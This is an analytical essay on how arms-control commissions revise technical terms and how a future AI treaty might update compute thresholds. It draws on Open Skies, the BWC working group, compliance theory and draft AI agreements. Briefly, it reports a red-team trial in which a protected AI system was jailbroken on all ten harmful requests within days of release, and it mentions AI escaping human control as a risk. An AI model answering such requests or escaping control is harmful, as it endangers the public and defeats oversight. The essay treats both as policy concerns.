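A dispute between Georgia and Russia, unrelated to cameras, stopped all normal observation flights in 2018. Georgia refused to support any distribution of quotas that included a Russian flight over Georgia, according to BITS (2018), a Berlin research centre. The two countries disagreed over the status of two breakaway regions that Russia had recognised as independent. Under Article III, if the commission could not agree on a state's quotas within three weeks, the previous year's stayed in place, but this did not keep the aircraft flying. The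 members agreed on quotas for 2019 only in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight* (2019).

The United States withdrew from Open Skies in November 2020. Russia announced in January 2021 that it would withdraw too, and in May the Biden administration told Moscow it would not rejoin, according to an online encyclopedia article, *Treaty on Open Skies*.

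The commission could agree on how to test a camera because the answer left every government about as exposed as before. It could do much less to resolve whether Russia could restrict flights over its territory or where Georgia's borders lay. Some American officials and legislators also doubted that the treaty was worth keeping, and better sensor rules were unlikely to change their minds. The remaining members could still fly over one another, whereas a two-country treaty like New START cannot continue after one country leaves.

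### Reviewing biology every five years

The BWC, which dates from 1972, has no organisation like the OPCW. A small Implementation Support Unit at the United Nations helps the convention's members with meetings and paperwork. The members review the convention at conferences held about every five years. Under Article XII, these reviews must take new scientific and technological developments into account.

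Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have relied on ad hoc panels and occasional papers from national delegations for scientific input, according to the International Science Council (2025), an association of scientific bodies. This suits countries with many biologists better than countries with few. In 2011 India submitted a *Proposal for structured and systematic review of science and technology developments*. The members later set up yearly expert meetings for 2018 to 2020, with two days each year for science (United Nations (2019)).

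The 2022 review conference went further by creating a working group to strengthen the convention and asking it to recommend a standing mechanism for reviewing science. The group had 15 meeting days a year and a broad agenda that also included verification, foreign assistance and confidence-building. It had to agree on everything by consensus.

*Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC* (Revill, 2023) set out three possible designs: a small body of selected experts, a body open to every member state, and a hybrid of the two. The working group chose the hybrid.

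 In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the process has four steps:

1. A review conference chooses broad themes by consensus, and the yearly meeting of member states can assign topics within them.
2. A Review Group, to which every member can send one expert, meets for four days a year and writes a general review.
3. A Reporting Committee of 25 experts meets for six days a year and writes findings and recommendations.
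4. The member states consider both documents at their next yearly meeting.

Both bodies adopt their texts by consensus but include minority views. Temporary groups of up to 15 people can study narrower questions if no state objects and someone provides the money.

The committee resembles the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes as a relevant model for the committee's composition. But the BWC has no Director-General to choose the experts or act on their advice, so under the draft the review conference would choose the members. The draft would also give the mechanism no authority over policy.

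### What the states could not agree on

States struggled to agree on even a purely advisory mechanism. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, says that most delegations broadly supported the draft but that Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions. At the session of 17–21 August 2026, the United States also opposed several passages.

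One dispute was over how often the states should receive scientific advice. Russia cited Article XII and wanted the reports to go to the review conference, which is held every five years. Britain replied that saving up five annual reports "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. Germany, Panama, Singapore and others also wanted yearly reports. Russia's legal argument was weak, because Article XII requires review conferences to consider new science but does not stop governments from reading about it sooner. The next day the delegates found a compromise in which the Review Group would report to the states every year and the review conference would receive a five-year compilation.

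States also disagreed about whether experts should declare conflicts of interest. Canada pointed out that scientists do this routinely. Russia wanted each government to vet its own nominees and feared that others would use groundless accusations to block experts. The Brazilian chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, asked whom they would punish if an expert lied. India suggested a voluntary declaration, which would address Russia's concern, but the experts with the most serious conflicts would probably not declare them.

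Other objections had little to do with scientific advice. Russia withheld its formal agreement to several paragraphs on the mechanism until other delegations accepted a passage elsewhere in the report. The United States alone rejected wording on geographical and gender balance among the experts. It also opposed a reference to China's Tianjin guidelines for scientists' conduct, although it had wanted the 2022 conference to endorse them, as Guthrie (2025) recalls.

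The chair set aside the hardest questions, including sanctions, the powers of the yearly meeting of member states, and which later decisions would need consensus. The consensus question matters a great deal for the science mechanism. If a review conference must choose the themes by consensus, a single government can keep an awkward subject off the agenda before any scientist has looked at it.

By the end of August, the delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of the report's text. The previous December, they had formally agreed on about half. The August figure overstates how close they are to success, because the agreement is provisional. If they cannot agree on the whole report, no state has to stand by the parts it has accepted.

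As of October 2026, the mechanism does not exist. The working group has one session left, on 7–11 December, and its report would then go to the 2027 review conference. The chair has urged delegates to find ways for that conference to put decisions into effect immediately, because some might otherwise have to wait until the next one in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

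### Fixed limits and the cost of refusing

The fixed 30-centimetre limit made the Open Skies delegates' work much easier. A government could accept digital cameras without deciding whether to reveal more of its bases, so the delegates could concentrate on test targets and file formats. The BWC has no comparable number, because its ban, like the CWC's general-purpose criterion, depends on intent. If scientists report that a dangerous technique has become easier, governments soon have to discuss verification and export controls, where they disagree most.

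A fixed limit can also become outdated. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that commercial satellites came to offer images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, finer than Open Skies aircraft could lawfully take. The members could have used the commission to consider a finer limit, but each government would then have had to decide how much more detail it was willing to reveal.

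Members of both treaties needed consensus, but blocking it had different consequences. An Open Skies member that blocked the rules for digital cameras would soon have had trouble finding film for its own cameras, while a BWC member that blocks the science mechanism keeps the convention as it is, which it may prefer.

The Open Skies delegates could also adopt each decision separately. The recording rules were ready in 2005, and states could use them without waiting five years for the camera rules. BWC members could likewise adopt the science mechanism on its own. That would probably be faster, but states that care more about the parallel plan for international assistance would lose some bargaining power, and any one of them could block it under the consensus rule.

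## Does the design of the body matter, or only relations between the states?

The Open Skies commission agreed on rules for digital cameras, while the SVC met twice over the 9M729 missile without settling anything. The difference might lie in the commissions' rules, in what each government stood to gain, or in how well the governments were getting on. Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about why states keep agreements. Their theories are mostly about treaties in general, but each has implications for what a standing body can do when a new weapon appears.

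### Misunderstanding or advantage

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. In their view, breaches more often occur because the treaty's wording is unclear, the state lacks the money or skill to do what it promised, or the promised changes take longer than expected. This became known as the managerial theory because it treats a breach as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish.

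They gave three reasons to expect states to comply. Following an existing rule takes less effort than reassessing its pros and cons every time, states negotiate treaties that suit them, and officials feel bound by the law. They admitted that nobody could prove this statistically. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

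On this theory, new technology mainly makes a treaty's words unclear, so a standing body should be able to settle most of the resulting questions by consultation. A more detailed treaty would still need such a body. Chayes and Chayes thought that detail creates loopholes, which require continuous revision and someone with authority to interpret the text.

The SA-5 radar dispute fits this well because the two governments disagreed about what counted as a test, and the SCC eventually defined the term. The 9M729 dispute fits badly because both governments knew what the INF Treaty banned, and Russia denied for years that the missile existed.

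Chayes and Chayes accepted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was an exception, but they added a detail that partly supports their theory. The United States had not reacted when the Soviets built earlier radars of the Pechora type up to 400 kilometres from the border, arguably still on the edge of the country. Some people thought this lack of reaction encouraged the Soviets to build the next one 700 kilometres inside. If so, asking about the earlier radars in the SCC might have prevented the worst breach of the ABM Treaty.

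They also argued that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, much as police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. The United States never seriously tried to leave the ABM Treaty over Krasnoyarsk, because the basic bargain against nationwide missile defences still held. This standard is sensible, but it doesn't excuse the SVC, because the 9M729 was exactly the kind of missile the INF Treaty was meant to ban.

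Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that high compliance proves very little, since states may keep their treaties because they choose undemanding ones. They imagined a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because the local orchestras still make few mistakes after losing 75 percent of them. She has overlooked that the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

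They argue that the important feature of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. They illustrated this with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent. In the model, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5 percent cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. The exact figures depend on their assumptions.

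SALT II has been called shallow because it would have let the two sides' nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, required more restraint, and its parties cheated more. One Japanese and one Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

The enforcement theory therefore predicts that a commission will handle a new technology when each government has to give up little. If the technology offers a large military advantage, the theory predicts that consultation will fail unless governments face a credible penalty for refusing to agree. None of the BCC's eight published agreements reduced either country's weapons, and no government was defending a right to use Novichok agents when the states listed them. Russia kept the 9M729, which had military value. The Soviets gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar after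 the United States refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar remained, although Gorbachev's change of policy could also explain that decision.

The INF Treaty is a harder case for this theory, because the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it without any formal penalty for refusing. Downs and colleagues conceded that the treaty looked deep but doubted that it was, because the Soviet political system was changing so much that earlier Soviet behaviour was a poor guide to what the Soviet Union would have done without a treaty. That caution is fair, but it makes the theory difficult to disprove, because one can explain the success of almost any demanding treaty by supposing that the states no longer wanted the weapons.

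Consultation and enforcement can also work together. The Americans used both when the Soviets were late dismantling missile launchers. Downs and colleagues describe a similar combination in the rules on oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978, governments mainly tried to limit what tankers discharged at sea, with little success. They then required separate ballast tanks, which were much easier to check than discharges, and let ports detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect.

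The SCC's 1985 rule on air-defence radars made the same move from something hard to observe to something easier, but it added no penalty.

### Choosing flexibility in advance

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied how states write treaties when they don't know what will happen next. She used a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty collection. One set of coders identified the problem each agreement had to solve, and another recorded its provisions, so that neither judgement would influence the other. The main results are in Koremenos (2016), *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book.

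| Provision | How common it was in the sample |
|---|---|
| Some form of flexibility | 96 percent of agreements |
| An end date | The typical agreement; over 80 percent in economics, just over half on the environment |
| Monitoring | Just over half of agreements |
| An international organisation's formal involvement in monitoring | 63 percent of disarmament agreements; under a quarter of other security agreements |
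| A procedure for settling disputes | About half of agreements |
| A new intergovernmental body | Not in the average agreement |

Koremenos concludes that states choose these provisions rationally, to fit the problem and the countries involved. Her earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005), found that states use end dates more when they face more uncertainty and are less willing to take risks. Koremenos (2019) argues that an end date can even make a promise more credible. This is presumably because a government that can leave lawfully on a known date has less reason to break the treaty before then.

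Koremenos disagrees with Chayes and Chayes about persuasion. When each state would do best by cheating while the other complied, she expects them to comply only if the agreement has a suitable procedure for resolving disputes or punishing violations. The punishment need not be written in the text. Koremenos (2011) argues that states may omit such provisions by design, and contrasts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which leaves punishment out, with the coffee agreements of the 1960s, which set it out in great detail. So the absence of a penalty from New START does not show that Russia or the United States expected to break it without being punished.

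Her theory, applied to standing bodies, predicts that states expecting technical change will build in reviews, end dates or simpler ways to revise the text, and will give a commission the powers their problem requires. The ABM Treaty's five-year reviews, New START's ten-year term and the CWC's procedure for changing its schedules all fit this prediction. But states can only provide for the uncertainties they anticipate. The INF Treaty's inspections were suited to eliminating known missiles and ended after 13 years, well before the first 9M729 test.

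New START's rule on new kinds of weapons is harder for Koremenos's theory to explain. The negotiators plainly expected such weapons, since they wrote an article about them, but they gave the Bilateral Consultative Commission no way to decide whether to count one toward the treaty's limits. Perhaps both governments wanted to keep their freedom, which would make the weak provision a rational choice. This is plausible, but almost any provision looks rational if we can guess freely at what the negotiators wanted. The pattern across her 234 agreements is better evidence for the theory than any single treaty.

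Her argument also makes it harder to attribute a commission's results to its design. If states give strong powers only to bodies from which they already expect cooperation, those bodies may succeed because of that expectation rather than their powers.

### Inspection and military secrets

Two governments that would both gain from a limit on weapons may still be unable to check it safely. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An inspector who looks for banned missiles at a base may also learn how to attack it. The two sides need enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that one side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

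Their model shows how much monitoring is enough. Leaving out the small discount for future gains, a state will not cheat secretly if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the joint gain from the agreement, G is what success would be worth to the cheater, and k is the cost of trying.

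Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The temptation to cheat is 3, so monitoring has to catch about 22 percent of unsuccessful attempts in each period. Satellites that catch 30 percent are enough without inspections. A new technology then raises G to 60, which raises the temptation to 5 and the required detection rate to about 44 percent, more than the satellites can catch. If any inspection that catches more than 40 percent would also expose the inspected country to attack, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

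Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after suspending its weapons programmes, because it thought the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general arms inspections because it feared revealing its own weaknesses. The powers did limit large warships, which they could count without inspections.

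A standing body should therefore have more success with technology that governments can check from a distance, or by examining something that reveals few secrets. Several commissions used such checks. Inspectors at Votkinsk measured railcars outside the plant, and under the BCC's agreement on flight-test data, recording stopped before the missile manoeuvred to release its warheads. The Open Skies commission limited digital cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres. In each case the negotiators or delegates controlled how much the other side could learn, and a permanent group of technical experts is well suited to working out such limits.

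Secrecy also helps explain why the two governments could not settle their argument over Reagan's missile-defence research. Chayes and Chayes report that the Pentagon set up a legal unit to check that each test complied with the ABM Treaty. The unit often approved a test because low power or some other design limit kept the device from working as part of a real missile defence. Outsiders could not necessarily see these limits, and the unit's rules were classified. The United States probably would not have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. American delegates could have explained the rules in the SCC, but might have had to reveal how the devices performed.

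The theory fits the 9M729 case less well. Opening the missile's fuel tank would have exposed some secrets, but that doesn't explain why Russia denied that the missile existed. The United States also left the ABM Treaty because it wanted a national missile defence, not because of inspections.

Better sensors may not ease the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and artificial intelligence can help a government both monitor an agreement and spy. American officials had a similar worry about Russia's digital cameras under Open Skies, even though the resolution limit had not changed.

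### The disputes that outsiders see

All these tests rely on publicly known cases, which are not a fair sample and make standing bodies look worse than they are. The public may never hear of a question that a commission settles in private, but when a commission fails, one government often makes a public accusation, as the United States did over the 9M729.

There is also an opposite bias, because governments may keep the hardest disputes away from a commission, which would make its record look better than if it had handled them. The United States had not raised Russia's new strategic weapons in the BCC by September 2018, six months after Putin presented them. The SCC left the size of the SS-19 to the SALT II negotiators.

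The two biases can be large. Suppose 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones arise under a treaty, and the commission can settle 90 percent of the easy questions but only 20 percent of the hard ones. The governments bring it all the easy questions and ten of the hard ones. It settles 56 of these 70, or 80 percent, but would have settled only 62 percent of the full hundred. If outsiders hear about all 14 failures but only one success in seven, they will count 8 successes in 22 cases, or 36 percent. A delegate who sees all 70 cases and a newspaper reader who hears about 22 could therefore honestly disagree about whether the commission works.

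The SCC's record up to 1979 is unusually good evidence because the State Department published a list of the questions both sides had raised. But it did so while the administration was trying to win support for SALT II, and the list ends four years before the United States raised the Krasnoyarsk radar. No such list can include questions that nobody raised, or violations that a government decided against committing because it expected awkward questions in Geneva.

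### The same states under different rules

One way to partly separate the effects of design and relations is to look at bodies whose rules stayed the same while relations changed. Under the same basic regulations, the SCC defined testing "in an ABM mode" in 1978 and then deadlocked over Krasnoyarsk for six years from 1983. Soviet leaders ended the deadlock after they changed their own policy. The BCC also kept its rules, but it stopped meeting after October 2021. These cases suggest that good procedure cannot overcome a government's decision not to settle or not to attend.

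Relations between states can improve for reasons that have little to do with the commission. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), domestic changes such as a new leader or social unrest can create enough uncertainty to make an arms agreement possible. Gorbachev's rise seems to fit this explanation, though it is only one case.

But bad relations do not always stop a commission from working. The BCC adopted two agreements in 2017, the year the United States publicly named the 9M729. Both governments still wanted New START's inspections, so they had a reason to keep the equipment rules up to date. War on the Rocks, a security policy website, similarly concludes from a wider range of cases that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

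The opposite comparison is between bodies with different rules when relations are roughly the same. In December 2021 Russia was refusing to settle several disputes with Western governments, and it opposed the OPCW decision against the law enforcement use of aerosols that act on the brain, which passed by 85 votes to 10. Russia could have blocked the same text in the SCC, the SVC or the BCC, so the voting rule clearly changed the result, though not necessarily Russia's conduct.

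## Keeping the technical terms of an AI treaty up to date

No treaty yet limits how developers train advanced AI, so no standing body has had to keep such limits up to date. But some domestic laws already contain technical thresholds, and researchers have drafted treaties that specify who could change such thresholds.

Most of these thresholds concern compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it performs well on a vast amount of data. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, but its developer can estimate how much compute the training will use.

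### Terms that would need revision

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present the most detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. The draft has at least four kinds of technical terms that could go out of date.

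| Term | Starting point in the draft | What could make it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | A ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, and monitoring above 10^22 | Better algorithms that need fewer operations |
| Restricted research | Work that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, or that undermines verification | A new way of building AI that the categories miss |
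| Evaluation methods | Tests that the treaty's technical body chooses | New techniques that get better results from an old model |
| Means of verification | Monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Training that works on smaller or scattered groups of chips |

Some leading models of 2025 exceeded 10^24 (a one followed by 24 zeros), including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24. The draft also sets a stricter limit of 10^23 for further training of existing models, because a developer could otherwise start with a powerful old model and improve it.

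Evaluation methods can fail quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) describes a trial in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system answer ten harmful requests. They often succeeded on individual requests, but none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that required developers to pass the private trial would have needed a stricter test within a week.

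### How Europe and California update their thresholds

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 51, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, requires the European Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency."

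The Commission, the EU's executive, can do this by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under a power the law has given it. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, and either can extend the deadline by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect without a new law.

A panel of independent scientists can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a particular model. The Commission can then place the model in the regulated group even if its training took less than 10^25 operations, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly combines a list with a broader rule. This approach is useful when a model becomes dangerous through a technique the threshold does not measure.

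The Commission has been slow to use its power over the threshold. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

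Meanwhile, the EU changed other parts of the same law by ordinary legislation. The Commission proposed those changes on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the governments approved them in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that they entered into force on 27 July 2026, 250 days after the proposal. So the simpler procedure does not seem to have delayed the threshold.

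A harder problem is deciding what the threshold is for. It should fall as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute if it marks a fixed level of danger, but rise as the leading models grow if it is meant to cover only those models. The EU's critics presumably want it to rise, since they worry about how many models it will cover. Article 51 seems to allow either, because "the state of the art" could mean the efficiency of training or the size of the largest models. Negotiators would have to settle the threshold's purpose in the treaty before asking a body to keep the number current.

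California took a different approach in SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI, which uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The Commission can change definitions itself but has no deadline for doing so. A treaty body would need both the power to change definitions and a deadline for reviewing them.

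### What two treaty drafts would allow

Scher and colleagues would give these decisions to two bodies. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would propose changes and monitor compliance. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would appoint the Director-General and could veto the technical body's decisions.

Finke starts from a similar limit on compute, in an agreement between China and NATO members, but focuses mainly on when the parties should raise it. During the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit safely. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

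| Question | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change? | The technical body, through its Director-General | A new organisation |
| Who decides? | The Executive Council | The parties |
| By what vote? | Consensus, with a veto for each Council member | Agreement of all parties, or perhaps of a chosen group |
| How fast? | At once in an emergency, for 30 days | After five years |
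| Who can object? | Council members | Any party whose agreement is required |
| How much notice must a departing state give? | 12 months | 4 months |

The emergency power is the most unusual part of either draft. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change a compute threshold, the number of chips that triggers monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

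If inspectors discovered a training method that halves the compute needed for a given result, the Director-General could lower the limit from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 that day. But if China or the United States refused to approve the change, the old limit would return after 30 days. A developer planning a large training run might be delayed only that long. The draft also leaves open whether the Director-General could then impose the same change again.

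The draft is unclear about whether the Council would have to approve each routine change or only refrain from vetoing it. The difference matters when a government doesn't respond, which the history of the arms control commissions suggests could happen. If silence counts as consent, the change takes effect, but if the Council has to approve it, one government can stop it without giving a reason.

Finke's five-year wait is better suited to raising a limit than to lowering one. The wait gives researchers time to learn which safety measures work, and governments time to see how the restrictions affect that research. But the proposal has no comparable procedure for tightening the limit if training becomes more efficient in the meantime.

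### What a delay of 600 days would cost

The listing of the Novichok agents gives a rough measure of how long a technical change can take. It took effect about 600 days after the first formal proposal.

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer needs 1/g^t of the original amount. A fixed limit on compute therefore becomes looser by a factor of g^t.

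Scher and colleagues use a g of 3, from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models*. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 operations would be about six times looser after 600 days (3^1.64 ≈ 6). A lawful training run could then produce a model that would originally have taken 6 × 10^24 operations, about twice the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, the parties would have to cut the limit to about 1.65 × 10^23. If g were 6, the limit would be about 19 times looser and would have to fall to about 5 × 10^22.

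The value of g is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute required halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a g between about 5.3 and 1.8. They studied how well language models up to 2023 predicted text, so their estimate leaves out much of the later gains from other kinds of training and from letting models work longer on each answer. A g of 6 is slightly above their range but does not seem far-fetched.

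| Procedure | Time | Loosening if g = 1.8 | If g = 3 | If g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change in the draft by Scher and colleagues, before the Council must approve it | 30 days | 1.05 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| EU delegated act, period for objections | 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Unopposed change to the chemical schedules | 360 days | 1.8 times | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
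| Listing of the Novichok agents | 600 days | 2.6 times | 6 times | 19 times |
| Wait for a review every three years | 3 years | 5.8 times | 27 times | 216 times |
| Wait for a review every five years | 5 years | 19 times | 243 times | 7,776 times |

These figures assume that progress continues at its past pace, but the treaty might slow it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient training, and if the ban reduced g to 1.5, the limit would be only about twice as loose after 600 days. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A body that met every year could not have predicted that jump from the average trend.

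Changing one threshold can also make another outdated. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. They leave groups of that size unmonitored partly because few people would spend two years on an illegal training run. But if the parties lowered the limit to 1.65 × 10^23, the same chips could reach it in about four months. The technical body would therefore have to lower the number of chips that triggers monitoring at the same time.

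That number cannot fall indefinitely, so even a body that always updated it on time could eventually have no useful lower number to set. With a g of 3, the equivalent of 16 chips would be about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor single chips and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible and think it would be morally undesirable anyway. They therefore want to restrict research as well as compute.

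### Faster ways to change a limit

The parties could avoid repeated votes by writing a formula into the treaty. For example, the limit could start at 10^24 and fall by a factor of three each year. Governments would know the schedule when they ratified the treaty, and anyone who wanted a looser limit would have to persuade the others to change it.

The formula could use the wrong rate. If it assumed a g of 3, the limit after three years would be eight times too loose if the true figure was 6, and eight times too strict if it was 1.5. The technical body could correct the rate each year using its own tests. This would probably work better than a fixed formula, provided the old rate stayed in force until the parties agreed on a new one.

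An expiry date would also force a decision, but its effect depends on what happens if the parties cannot agree. If the limit expires with no replacement, a government that dislikes it can refuse to negotiate and wait. If a stricter limit replaces it, the same government has a reason to make an offer. Finke warns that developers who expected a limit to lapse could spend the last months preparing for a burst of training, and that companies could concentrate their lobbying on the renewal.

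Interim limits would give governments time to negotiate while reducing the risk of waiting. The ABM Treaty's ban on deploying laser defences worked similarly. The 30-day rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues is weaker because the looser limit returns if the two governments disagree. The parties could instead keep an emergency limit in place until the Council voted to remove it, but then either the United States or China could keep a mistaken limit in force by refusing to vote.

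The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already controls. They try for consensus first, but if they fail they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. The change binds every member without ratification, normally six months after formal notification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

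An AI treaty could copy this division. Members could lower an existing training limit by vote but would need an amendment to regulate something new, such as how long people may run a model after training it. Proposals under the Montreal Protocol must circulate six months before a meeting, so a change takes at least about a year. If g is 3, the limit would be about three times looser by then. This process is faster than the Novichok timetable but too slow for emergencies.

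The voting rule would also be harder to transfer. The United States and China would be unlikely to let other countries outvote them on their own AI industries. They might accept a two-thirds vote that had to include both of them, but each would then keep its veto. The rule would mainly prevent other members from blocking changes that the two agreed on.

### Consent, capture and mistakes

All these devices let someone change what a country's companies may do without asking its legislature again. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council amend even the main articles by consensus, while other members could only send it recommendations. A country outside the Council might therefore become bound by different terms from those it accepted when it joined. Its practical remedy would be to leave, which would mean giving up its large groups of AI chips or making them permanently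 inoperable. The US Senate would also lose its usual vote on amendments.

A better compromise would be for legislatures to approve a range. They could, for example, ratify a limit of 10^24 and allow the body to lower it as far as 10^23. The body could act quickly within that range, but would need ratification to go beyond it. A tenfold range would last about two years with a g of 3, or a little over 15 months with a g of 6. Legislatures would then vote again each time the range ran out, which would give them a reason to ask how well the body had used its discretion.

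Capture is another risk. A company that would earn billions from a higher limit has an incentive to influence the people who set it. Finke expects developers to work towards meeting the formal conditions for a higher limit regardless of what those conditions are meant to achieve. If the parties could raise the limit only after a period without serious accidents, an opponent of AI might also cause an accident to keep the limit in place.

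A small technical staff would depend on companies for information, which would make capture more likely. In July 2026, days before the Commission gained the power to demand access to models, the EU unit that evaluates advanced models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A treaty body that had to inspect data centres, review training code and test models in many countries would need far more people. It could hire experts from the industry, but many of them would have friends, investments or future jobs there.

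A fast procedure can also produce bad rules. If a faulty test made an ordinary medical model look dangerous, a Director-General might halt a whole class of useful research. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger and provide for exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing. They also want major revisions reviewed carefully, partly so that overzealous officials do not inconvenience the public for little benefit.

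If the consultative body sets a limit too low, it can raise the limit the next month, though developers will have lost time and money. If it sets the limit too high, someone may train a dangerous model and publish it before the body reacts. This seems a good reason to make limits easier to tighten than to loosen, at least for short periods. Governments would still need some protection against a body that kept tightening limits, because a country that expected this might never join the treaty.

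### Private developers, copied models and hidden training

The arms control commissions dealt mostly with weapons that governments owned, so delegates could get answers from their own ministries. The leading AI developers in the United States are private companies, and a delegate may know less about their latest models than the companies' engineers do. To answer another country's questions, a government would first need laws requiring companies to report to it.

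Inspections would also expose commercial secrets. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a training run above 10^22 operations would have to submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. Companies would worry about losing their best methods to foreign competitors, and governments about losing a military advantage.

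Software is also much easier to copy than a missile. The United States and the Soviet Union could saw missiles apart and count the pieces, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download them. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using these models, and would instead try to prevent large modifications to them. A body that lowered a threshold could therefore affect future models but usually could not remove earlier ones from circulation.

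National technical means would reveal less about AI than they did about missiles. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can find data centres with 100,000 H100 chips, which need a lot of space and electricity, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Finding a data centre also doesn't show what its chips are doing, and its owner can switch it from answering customers' questions to training a banned model without changing anything visible from space. The Krasnoyarsk radar raised a similar question about purpose, but the Soviets could not quickly turn it to face another way.

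Inspectors could install monitoring equipment, and engineers might eventually build reliable monitoring into the chips. Scher and colleagues expect the built-in monitoring to take another two to five years to develop, plus time to replace or modify existing chips. Until then, they would rely on physical inspections, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. As the technology improved, the body would have to decide when a remote check was good enough to replace an inspector.

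AI is in one respect easier to control than biology or chemistry, because training the most advanced models has required thousands of specialised chips, which a few companies make. Governments can track new chips from the factory much more easily than they can track everyone who knows how to make a nerve agent. But this advantage lasts only while advanced training needs so many chips, which is another reason to keep testing what small groups of chips can do.

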